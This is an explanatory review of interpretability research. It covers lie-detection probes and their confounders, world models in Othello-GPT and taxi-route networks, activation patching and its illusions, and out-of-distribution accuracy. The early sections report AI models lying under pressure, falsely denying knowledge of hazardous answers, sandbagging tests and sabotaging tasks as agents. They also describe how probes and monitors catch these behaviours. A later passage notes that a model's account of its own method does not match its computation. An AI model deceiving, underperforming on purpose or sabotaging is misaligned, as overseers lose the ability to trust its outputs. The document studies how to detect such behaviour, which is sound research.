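In much of the training data for lie probes, the true answer is also the likely one and the one that follows instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on data that separates these properties. They started with true and false statements written as chat replies, then added questions with an instruction to answer wrongly. In one example, the model is told to always answer "No" and is asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both possible replies, with "Yes" labeled as true and "No" as false. The model is much more likely to answer "No", so a probe that relied on likelihood or obedience would get these examples wrong. To fit all the data, the probe needs a direction that distinguishes true from false replies whether or not truth agrees with these cues.

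Adding these questions raised the compliance test score from 0.105 to 1.000 and the shared-persona score from 0.885 to 0.976. A version that used only the original topics (cities and Spanish vocabulary) did just as well, so the improvement did not depend on adding chemistry. The perfect compliance score is unsurprising, because the researchers trained the probe on similar conflicts. The persona results are better evidence, because the training data contained no personas. The probe had the most difficulty with fictional characters, and with Gemma 3 its shared-persona score for the wizard was only 0.693.

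In Gemma 4, a probe passed the three tests but still failed on role-play. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000 on likelihood, 1.000 on persona belief and 0.990 on compliance. It scored only 0.171 in the shared-persona test, though an observer could reasonably have expected it to cope with role-play. The "helpful AI" probe showed the reverse pattern, scoring 0.257 on likelihood and 0.001 on persona belief but 0.916 in the shared-persona test. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounders probably remain and that their own probe may fail because of them.

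*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) also traces probe failures to the training data. The researchers trained 2,000 probes on factual statements that followed an instruction to be honest or deceptive. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, and the choice of facts for 2.5%. With a standard pair of instructions, the AUROC was 0.374 on a set of lies that the model told under pressure about facts it knew. A pair that mentioned pressure raised the AUROC to 0.697, although the researchers chose that pair after seeing the results. They argue that deception takes several forms, and that developers should train a probe for the form that concerns them.

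Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on deceptive role-play and tested it on *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. Its AUROC was 0.606, but a probe trained on sandbagging reached 0.869, so the first probe had missed information in the activations. The first probe did nearly as well as the second when the researchers limited it to about 14 directions, but they needed labeled examples of sandbagging to choose those directions.

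Better training data can make probes useful in practice. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes trained on a large set of falsehoods caught more sabotage by AI agents than a separate language model monitor did at the same false-alarm rate.

### Lies and honest denials in the same words

Probes have had especially hard trouble with lies in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although other tests show that it does know. On the part of the benchmark Liars' Bench that contains these lies, Moustafa and colleagues' standard probes had AUROCs of 0.13 and 0.14, depending on the layer, while a probe trained on examples from that part reached about 0.95.

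Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, tried to detect these lies without training on any labeled lies. They had language models play honest and deceptive roles and took the difference between the average activations. With Llama 3.3 70B, one of the resulting directions, based on roles that deny or admit knowledge, flagged 88% of the lies and only about 6% of the honest answers. But nearly all the honest answers claimed knowledge. The direction also flagged 95% of the 135 that truthfully denied it, so it was detecting denials, whether or not they were lies.

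The researchers then compared only the 78 lies and 112 honest replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Their three main role-play directions had AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.72, above the 0.5 expected from guessing, but the best few percent of 1,000 random directions scored above 0.73 on the same replies. The lies and the honest replies answered different questions, so a direction could partly separate them without detecting lies.

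They also built a *knowledge direction* from 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details about real places. They inserted the same denial after every question, so the wording of the reply could not distinguish the two groups. On identical replies, this direction did better than nearly all random directions with Llama (0.793) and Mistral (0.840), and narrowly with Qwen (0.602). It did not do so with Gemma (0.585), for which there were only 34 lies. The direction may partly reflect the kind of question and not whether the model knows the answer, because a classifier given only the question text could tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones 95% of the time.

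## Does predicting the next step well show that a model has learned the rules?

People often infer from a model's accurate predictions that it has learned the rules behind them. If a model keeps naming legal moves in a board game, they might conclude that it contains a representation of the board, and if it predicts orbits, that it contains the law of gravity. Researchers call an internal stand-in for whatever produced the data a *world model*. They have tested this inference mostly on small networks trained on games, routes and orbits, because they know the true rules in those cases.

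### How little a legal move can reveal

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. A player may choose any column with space left. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

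In games like this, two different positions always allow different continuations, but the difference may appear only after many moves. Two boards whose columns are filled to different heights allow the same moves until a column fills up on one of them. A model that is right about the next move 99% of the time may therefore have learned almost none of the rules, although a model that was right in every position would have learned them completely.

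Vafa and colleagues therefore look beyond the next step. Their *compression* test takes two sequences of moves that lead to the same position and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. Their *distinction* test takes sequences that lead to different positions and checks whether the model allows the continuations that are legal after only one of them.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

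Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change color. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares. They did not give it the rules or the board. In new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memory of whole games can't explain this, because a version trained without games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of 0.02%.

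Probes with a hidden layer could read the contents of the squares from the network's activations with an error rate as low as 1.7%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such a probe might have worked out the board by itself. But Li and colleagues also altered the activations until the probe's output changed for one square. Measured against the legal moves on the altered board, the average number of errors in the network's predictions fell from 2.68 to 0.12. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, so the network does use something like a board.

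They wrongly concluded, however, that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form, because linear probes for black, white and empty squares had error rates above 20%. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. With those labels, linear probes were up to 99.6% accurate.

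Knowing that the network represents the board doesn't explain how it works out what is on it. A 2024 interim report, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, found many rules that each cover a small part of the board. For example, when someone has just played on A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty, one rule shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 toward "opponent's disc". This is wrong if B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move, and later layers then have to correct it. The report also found neurons that detect particular lines of discs that make a move legal. Its best guess was that the network has only a collection of such rules, though the evidence could not rule out that the network also has a single compact algorithm.

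Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for these rules automatically. Decision trees at most four questions deep described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer well. Switching off the neurons for one line of discs reduced the probability of the matching move much more when that line made the move legal than when another line did. But the move often kept much of its probability, so the rules they found are only part of the mechanism.

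The two readings are compatible if Othello-GPT represents the board and uses many local rules to compute it. A commenter on the interim report points out that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also runs as a long series of local checks. If a computer made all the checks at once, someone watching the hardware might not recognize the algorithm. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it can't update the board one move at a time through a game of up to 60 moves.

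Even the first description may not cover the whole game. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did. Simpler rules may be enough at that stage, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions late in the game, so the network seems to use more than one method.

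Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that linear probes on Othello-GPT can distinguish three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, trapping no discs and moving out of turn. The activations therefore contain information about the rules as well as the board, though the network may not use it to choose moves.

### A map of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on routes between Manhattan intersections, using locations from taxi records. Each example gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "southwest". One network was trained on the shortest routes, one on the shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and one on random walks. Nearly 100% of the next turns the networks predicted were legal. When given new pairs of starts and destinations, the first network found the shortest route 97% of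 the time.

On the compression test, however, the three networks scored 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50, where a true map would score 1. Vafa and colleagues then added detours by replacing some of a network's turns with random legal ones. The table shows how often the whole route was still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
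| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

They also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. Their procedure kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route could not otherwise fit. Some streets on the resulting map were labeled northwest but ran east, and others would have needed flyovers. When they put random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, the map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network was far from having recovered Manhattan's street map.

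Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a faithful map inside the same network. They could identify 99.6% of the intersections from its activations with at least 90% accuracy. When they changed the network's internal record of its position to another intersection, it usually chose the correct turn from there. They also tested individual streets by activating one intersection and supplying a direction. The correct next intersection was the most strongly activated 77% of the time.

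The network had difficulty keeping track of its position on the map. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activity. In training, routes began about nine moves from the destination, but in the map-drawing test the median distance was 32. Late in a long route, when the destination was still far away, the signal for the current position weakened and another intersection's pattern could dominate. The network then chose a turn that would have been legal at that intersection. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of routes without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on their version of the detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. Many detours still failed, so this explanation may be incomplete.

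The claim that this network has no coherent map therefore led to a correct prediction of trouble on detours but gave the wrong cause. Failures in behavior can mislead an observer about the mechanism just as successes can. The original conclusion holds up better for the two networks trained on shortest routes. In those networks, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of the intersections with the same accuracy, though both networks represented and used the direction of the destination.

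### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. On new systems its predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 means that the predictions account for all the variation. Newton's laws had generated the data, so the researchers asked whether the network used the quantities in those laws when it learned something new. They call their method an *inductive bias probe*, but it trains the whole network on new tasks and doesn't read its activations:

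1. Choose the world model to test. Here, the state of a system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Invent 100 small tasks, each with an answer that depends only on the state in some simple way.
3. Train a separate copy of the network on a few examples of each task.
4. Have every copy give answers for the same new orbits.
5. Compare the answers with those of a simple model that receives the true state. If the network also generalizes from the state, two orbits in similar states should get similar answers across the tasks.

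The network did poorly, often giving similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. Vafa and colleagues also trained it to predict the force on each planet, then searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not include the distance. When the predictions came from a model given the true state, the search found the correct law every time.

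*From Prediction to Understanding* (Serre and Pavlick, 2025) compares this case to Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles that ancient astronomers used to predict accurately where planets would appear. The astronomers' theory was false, and they could not have used it to predict how a planet would move around a heavier sun.

A closer comparison may be with Kepler, who correctly described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them with forces. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the 2025 network was handicapped because it received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols. It had to learn which symbols stood for neighboring places, and it learned this only roughly. They trained new networks on ordinary numbers with added noise, and varied how many earlier positions the networks could use.

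In the network given 100 earlier positions, probes could recover the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). In the network given only two, they could recover the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). The network given 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, so choosing by accuracy would have favored the one with the poorer representation of force. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the networks used the information that the probes could recover.

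The 2025 study also applied its test to Othello, using random yes-or-no labels for boards. Networks trained on the game did not reliably treat move sequences alike when they led to the same board. Those further trained to reproduce the board often produced one with some wrong squares but the right legal moves. The networks seemed to group boards by the moves they allowed. This doesn't contradict the interventions on Othello-GPT, since a network may use a board to predict moves without relying on it when learning another task.

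### Correct sums from many small rules

Arithmetic is a similar case in large language models. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in a problem and raise the probability of the answers that fit it. For 226 − 68, one such rule might favor answers between 150 and 180, and another might favor answers that end in 8. Both rules favor 158, 168 and 178, and further rules can pick out 158. Someone who saw only correct answers might assume that the model subtracts digit by digit. Vafa and colleagues cite this finding and the local rules in Othello-GPT as support for their view that such models rely on heuristics.

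Asking a model how it got its answer may not reveal the method it used. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the approximate size of the sum, another computed its last digit from the 6 and the 9, and together they produced 95. When asked for its method, the model gave the one taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens. Both methods add the last digits, but the researchers found no carrying in the computation they traced. The model had learned to explain addition from text that people wrote, and had separately learned a way to do it. An observer who believed the explanation would still have predicted the answer correctly.

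### Which kind of success would be enough?

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that good performance does imply a world model if it extends over enough distribution shifts. A *causal model* states which variables affect which others, and therefore what would happen if someone changed one of them. Their theorem is about an agent that observes part of its environment, makes a decision and receives a payoff. If its decisions stay close to the best possible ones across a large enough set of shifts, they contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the variables that affect the payoff. The closer the decisions are to the best ones, the more accurate the model, and for perfect decisions it is exact. The theorem has several conditions:

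- The shifts include changes to each relevant variable and random mixtures of those changes.
- The agent receives information about each shift and can adapt its decisions to it.
- Its decisions do not change the other variables that determine the payoff.
- No single way of deciding is best in every environment.

It also leaves out rare environments in which the numbers happen to cancel exactly.

An agent's decisions can reveal its causal model. Suppose an agent wins a dollar for correctly guessing whether a lamp is lit, and the lamp needs both a bulb and a closed switch to light. The experimenter closes the switch with probability *q* and otherwise removes the bulb. If closing the switch lights the lamp with probability *p*, the chance that the lamp is lit is *qp*, so the best guess changes from "dark" to "lit" when *qp* reaches 0.5. If the agent changes its guess at *q* = 0.625, then *p*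 must be 0.8. With enough mixtures of interventions like this one, the experimenter can work out the other causal relationships, but can't tell from the guesses how the agent stores them or what algorithm it uses.

A model can predict well on data like its training data without having learned the rules, because different causes can produce the same correlations. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, give the example of students who spend the least time on homework and get the best grades. Homework might lower grades, or able students might finish sooner. Either explanation can be used to predict an ordinary student's grade from the hours worked, and more records of the same kind won't show which is right. But the two explanations imply different results if a teacher halved everyone's homework. A network trained only to predict grades can do so without learning which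 explanation is correct.

The taxi networks were trained on only a narrow range of situations, so their nearly perfect next-turn predictions did not satisfy the theorem's conditions. But their failures on detours don't prove that they had no map, since an agent can have a good model and use it badly, as the random-walk network did.

### Partial models and small networks

One objection to the negative results is that a partial or unfamiliar model is still a model. Kepler's ellipses describe real orbits, and grouping Othello boards by their legal moves keeps exactly the information needed to predict which moves are legal next. Othello-GPT's representation of the board looked nonlinear until researchers stopped labeling discs by color. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their tests require someone to specify a world model in advance. A poor result is evidence that the network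 didn't learn that model, but it doesn't show what the network learned instead.

Another objection is that most of these networks were small and were trained on only one kind of data. Othello-GPT has 25 million parameters, the orbit network 109 million and the largest taxi networks 1.5 billion. Size alone may not solve the problem, since Beckmann and colleagues found that smaller networks trained on random walks completed more detours than the large one (77.5% against 63.1%).

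The 2024 taxi study also tested general-purpose language models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the seating. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further statements each set allowed, and it scored only 0.21 on the compression test. Today's models are far more capable and might do much better, but solving the puzzles with a determined seating would not be enough to show this, because GPT-4 solved those and still scored low on the compression test.

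## Can experiments on a model's internals establish its mechanism?

The best evidence that Othello-GPT uses an internal board came from changing its activations and finding that its predicted moves changed to match. This is a stricter test than checking answers, because a proposed mechanism must predict what the network does after the change as well as before it. But researchers have found several ways a wrong mechanism can pass this test.

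### Removing a part or swapping a value

The simplest intervention is *ablation*, which means disabling part of a network, for instance by setting its activations to zero, and seeing what goes wrong. Removing part-of-speech information from BERT was an ablation. If nothing goes wrong, the network may still have been using the disabled part, because another part can do the same job.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. A network receives a 0 or a 1, copies it into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Setting either unit to 0 never changes the output, because the other still holds the input. Someone who ablated one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters. Someone looking for the smallest part that works alone could choose either unit, with no reason to prefer one. An experimenter can show that the network uses both by entering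 a 0 and setting only A to 1, then only B. The output becomes 1 each time. Language models can also compensate for a disabled part, which McGrath and colleagues called the "hydra effect" in 2023.

Setting A to 1 gives it the value it would have had on a different input. Researchers call this an *interchange intervention*, or activation patching. It has three steps:

1. Run the network on a *source* input and record one internal value.
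2. Run it on a *base* input, but replace the same internal value with the recorded one.
3. Let the network finish, and compare its output with what the proposed mechanism would give after the same swap.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, used such swaps to study Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They told it to say yes only if a price was between two amounts. Suppose it checks the price against each bound separately and says yes if both checks succeed. Copying the result of the lower-bound check from one run into another should then have this effect:

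| Run | Range in dollars | Price | Above lower bound? | Below upper bound? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 3.00 to 8.00 | 9.00 | Yes | No | No |
| Base | 2.00 to 7.00 | 1.50 | No | Yes | No |
| Base after the swap | 2.00 to 7.00 | 1.50 | Yes (copied) | Yes | Yes |

The predicted answer is wrong for a price of 1.50, and neither run gave it before the swap. If the swap only carried over the source's answer, the output would be "no", so this example can distinguish that outcome from the predicted one.

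Wu and colleagues compared four accounts of what Alpaca might do:

- It checks the lower bound as a separate step.
- It checks both bounds as separate steps.
- It finds the midpoint of the range and checks whether the price is within half the range's width of it.
- It stores the range as a single item and checks whether the price falls inside.

All four give the right answer to every question, but they predict different effects from swaps. In the base run above, the midpoint is 4.50 and half the width is 2.50, so a price of 1.50 is too far from the midpoint. If Alpaca uses midpoints, copying in a midpoint of 3.00 from another run should change its answer from no to yes.

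*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the account predicts. The two accounts with separate checks reached about 0.85, which was also Alpaca's accuracy on the original questions. These two accounts are compatible because one describes less of the process than the other. The midpoint and single-item accounts reached about 0.72. Swapping randomly chosen parts of the activations gave about 0.50 for the accounts with separate checks and 0.60 for the other two. Since 0.72 is above 0.60, a researcher who had thought only of the midpoint account could have taken the result as partial confirmation.

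### Finding what to swap

Language models usually spread a value such as "above the lower bound" over many neurons. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) looks for the directions in activation space that hold it. For a single direction *v* of length 1, a swap turns the base run's activation vector into:

*h*′ = *h*base + (*v*·*h*source − *v*·*h*base) *v*

This changes how far the activations lie along *v* and leaves everything perpendicular to *v* unchanged. DAS starts with an arbitrary direction, makes many swaps, and gradually adjusts the direction so that the network's outputs agree more often with the account's predictions. The network's weights stay fixed. To allow for several directions, the version for Alpaca adjusted a rotation of the whole activation space, a matrix of 16.8 million numbers, and also learned how many directions each value needed. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) report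 in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* that DAS has done best on benchmarks for locating such values, and they use the results to forecast a model's errors.

The theory behind these experiments is *causal abstraction*. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some mapping connects their internal states so that a change in one has the same effect as the matching change in the other. A high IIA is evidence of such a match. But DAS searches for directions that produce the predicted outputs, so a high IIA may partly reflect the search rather than the network's mechanism.

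### Swaps that open an unused route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen in a network with three hidden units. For an input *x*, the units hold *x*, 0 and *x*, and the output is the sum of these values weighted by 0, 2 and 1. The output is therefore *x*, and it comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is *dormant*, meaning that it is always 0 on real inputs.

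With 1 as the base input and 5 as the source, swapping along the direction that combines the first two units equally changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping the input itself would give the same output, although the network normally uses neither of those two units to compute its answer. The swap used the variation in the disconnected unit to activate the dormant one.

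Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The model reads that Mary and John went shopping and that John then gave some milk to someone, and it should fill in "Mary" as the recipient. Kevin Wang and others had already traced how the model does this. Some attention heads signal which name to ignore, and later heads copy the other name. The feed-forward layer between them, a block of neurons that processes each word position separately, seemed to contribute almost nothing.

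DAS nevertheless found a direction in that layer that appeared to carry the position of the names. The researchers compared it with a direction in the *residual stream*, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. They measured the percentage by which each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, in log odds. At 100%, the model has no preference on average, and above 100% it prefers the wrong name. The table also gives the share of swaps after which the model chose the wrong name, as intended.

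| What they swapped | Feed-forward layer: loss of preference | Wrong name chosen | Residual stream: loss of preference | Wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| All the activations there | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

These comparisons are the proposed safeguard, and they distinguished the two cases here. In the feed-forward layer, removing the part of the direction that later computation ignores eliminated most of the effect, and swapping the whole layer slightly strengthened the correct answer. In the residual stream, the effect remained in both checks. The test sentences used names, objects, places and templates absent from the DAS training data, so testing on fresh examples would not have exposed the misleading direction.

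In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that DAS had found nothing in the feed-forward layer, since the swap produced the intended answer only 4.2% of the time, and that nobody using IIA would therefore have been misled. They also point out that a model's preference can fall by half without changing any answers. Makelov and colleagues consider a 46.7% drop in preference important because several parts of a model often contribute to one signal, and three parts with that much influence could together change the answer.

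Wu and colleagues also argue in their reply that the check for a disconnected part can reject a genuine finding. In the three-unit network, even the direction of the third unit has such a part, because raising that unit by 2 while lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. They calculate that removing this part reduces the output after the swap from 5 to 1.8. But they leave the remaining direction shorter than length 1, which weakens the swap. Rescaling it to length 1 gives hidden values of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5 again. The misleading direction also gives 5 under this check, because only one direction in the hidden layer affects the output. The small network therefore can't show whether the check works, and the evidence for it comes from GPT-2.

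Makelov and colleagues also found directions in a larger GPT-2 model that could make it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that each search used a single pair of facts and tested the result on the same pair. A direction found this way only has to make the model replace one fact's answer with the other's, and it would probably fail on other facts. They recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

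The dispute also affects methods that edit facts by changing a model's weights. Hase and colleagues found that one such method works even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues show that these edits are roughly equivalent to swaps along a single direction, so they too may work through a dormant route. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of where the model stores the fact.

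### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even when every swap gives the predicted result, other accounts may fit just as well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for every account that fit, using networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in many ways. For example, one can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or check separately whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is 1.

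The researchers first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that give the right answers with everything else removed. They found 85 perfect ones. On average, there were about 536 consistent ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logical steps. They then took two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that matched each algorithm's steps. They found 159 mappings with a perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

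These totals exaggerate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. Those could be the same mechanism at the level of the algorithm. But two different algorithms also passed perfectly, so the algorithm was uncertain as well as its location.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four tasks. The ambiguity also appeared in a richer task than XOR, which has only four possible inputs apart from added noise. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones,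 the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' output.

Statisticians call a quantity *non-identifiable* if the available evidence fits more than one value of it. *Dead Salmons* applies this idea to explanations and recommends a wider range of interventions, because each new kind can shrink the set of explanations that fit all the results exactly but can't enlarge it. In its network with units A and B, ablation left three possible circuits, and setting the values of individual units left only the correct one. The researchers had built the network's mechanism by hand, so they could check the answer. They also knew in advance which interventions would distinguish the possible circuits, which nobody knows for a large model.

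### When the mapping does the work

DAS normally looks for straight directions, but the definition of causal abstraction allows mappings of any complexity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a limit on complexity, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The theorem assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can;
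- every layer keeps enough information to identify the input exactly;
- some setting of each layer can produce any of the possible outputs;
- the network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

If a layer still identifies the input, a complicated enough mapping can compute any of the algorithm's intermediate steps from that layer's activations, whether or not the network computes them. After a swap, the mapping can produce activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts. The mapping then carries out the algorithm, and the network only supplies the activations it uses.

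Sutter and colleagues tested this with the task about Mary and John, using Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their proposed algorithm first checks whether the two names come in the same order both times, then picks the answer. With non-linear mappings, the algorithm's IIA was 100% on models of every size before training, when their weights were still random. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer mapping gave a nearly perfect IIA throughout training. Such matches are not always easy to find, however. On another task, one algorithm's IIA stayed near 50% even with a non-linear mapping, probably because the mapping was too small.

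One safeguard is to allow only linear mappings. In the largest Pythia model, their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's real ability. But it sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so even a linear mapping may partly learn the task itself. Linear mappings can also miss information that a network stores nonlinearly. And they don't prevent the problem with dormant routes, since the misleading direction in GPT-2 was linear.

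When none of the test names had appeared in the data used to fit the non-linear mapping, the mapping's IIA was low. Testing on new names therefore showed that the mapping had memorized its training data, although new examples had not revealed the dormant route in GPT-2.

### Findings in untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that matched the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had tested so many points in the brain that some matched by chance. *Dead Salmons* collects similar results from AI research. Randomizing a classifier's weights can leave its heatmaps looking plausible. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few "features" that people can name, find apparently meaningful features even in untrained language models.

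The proposed safeguard is to repeat the whole analysis on copies of the network with random weights. If *B* is the number of random copies and *k* is the number that score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is:

*p* = (1 + *k*)/(1 + *B*)

With 100 random copies, the lowest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. *Dead Salmons* reports tests of this method on three kinds of probe. Probes for whether a film review was positive did far better than guessing on every layer of BERT, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those of the 100 random copies on any layer. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better on BERT than on the random copies only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain this information, since much of it is already in the vectors that represent individual words and survives a pass through random layers.

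The third test concerned claims that language models learn a map of the world. A probe on Pythia's initial word vectors predicted the coordinates of places with an *R*² of about 0.45. Passing those vectors through random layers lowered the *R*² to about 0.38 by the last layer. Probes on the trained model's final layers did significantly better than those on the random layers, so training had added some information about location.

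These tests covered only probes. The untrained Pythia models provide a similar comparison for swaps. A perfect IIA on a trained model means little if the same kind of mapping also gets a perfect IIA on a random one. The random swaps in the Alpaca study kept the trained model and replaced only the learned directions, so they did not test how well DAS would do on an untrained model. Even a higher IIA on the trained model than on random ones would not settle which explanation is right, since two algorithms can both fit a trained model better than a random one.

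### Features that change with the data

A finding can also hold for one set of inputs and fail for another. A sparse autoencoder learns its features from activations on a particular collection of texts. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kissane and colleagues in which a feature linked to refusing requests appeared in chat data but did not carry over to ordinary web text in the same model. Bolukbasi and colleagues found a similar problem with individual neurons in 2021. People often name a neuron after the texts that activate it most, and different collections of text can lead to conflicting names.

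Lee and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the example of an imaginary model that translates into Spanish, where the word for "doctor" shows gender. In the model's training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that activates for these people and leads to the masculine form could represent either "doctor" or "male". If it represents "doctor", the model is treating doctors as men by default, but if it represents "male", the neuron's role is harmless. Swapping the neuron's value between sentences from the training data would have the same effect in both cases. To tell which concept the neuron represents, researchers need a discriminating input, such as a sentence about a man with another job.

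Wu and colleagues applied this safeguard to the account of how Alpaca checks prices. They varied the inputs and the instructions, and report that IIA remained around 85% even in tests well outside the original setting.

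## Can anyone tell, before the inputs change, which models will fail?

Someone who understands how a model works should be able to forecast what it will do with kinds of input that nobody has tested. Researchers can judge how much that understanding adds by comparing these forecasts with simpler ones. The simplest is that the model with the best in-distribution accuracy will also do best after the inputs change.

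### Accuracy on the line

This forecast often works. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared the in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy of more than 3,000 models, from modern neural networks to much older methods. In one comparison, they took models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labeled photographs, and tested them on a newer collection that other researchers had put together in much the same way. The models were less accurate on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed almost the same. On a plot of one accuracy against the other, the models fell close to a straight line (*R*² = 0.997). Training a model for longer or giving it more data moved it along the line but not away from it.

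To get straight lines, Miller and colleagues rescaled both axes with the *probit transform*, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. It turns 50%, 84% and 98% into about 0, 1 and 2, so an improvement from 84% to 98% counts as much as one from 50% to 84%. The fit was nearly as good for satellite images from later years (0.984). For wildlife photographs from new cameras, the fit was 0.881 for models first trained on a large general image collection and only 0.536 for the others.

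The line lets a developer guess which of two models will do better, but predicting how well either will do requires first testing some models on labeled data from the new source. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) describes how Baek and colleagues avoid the need for labels by measuring how often pairs of models give the same answer. Where accuracies follow a line, these rates of agreement follow one too. But models that share a shortcut agree more often, even when they are wrong, so they can look more accurate than they are.

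Miller and colleagues also found exceptions, including Camelyon17, in which models look for tumors in images of tissue. Among models that were 95% accurate at familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the variation.

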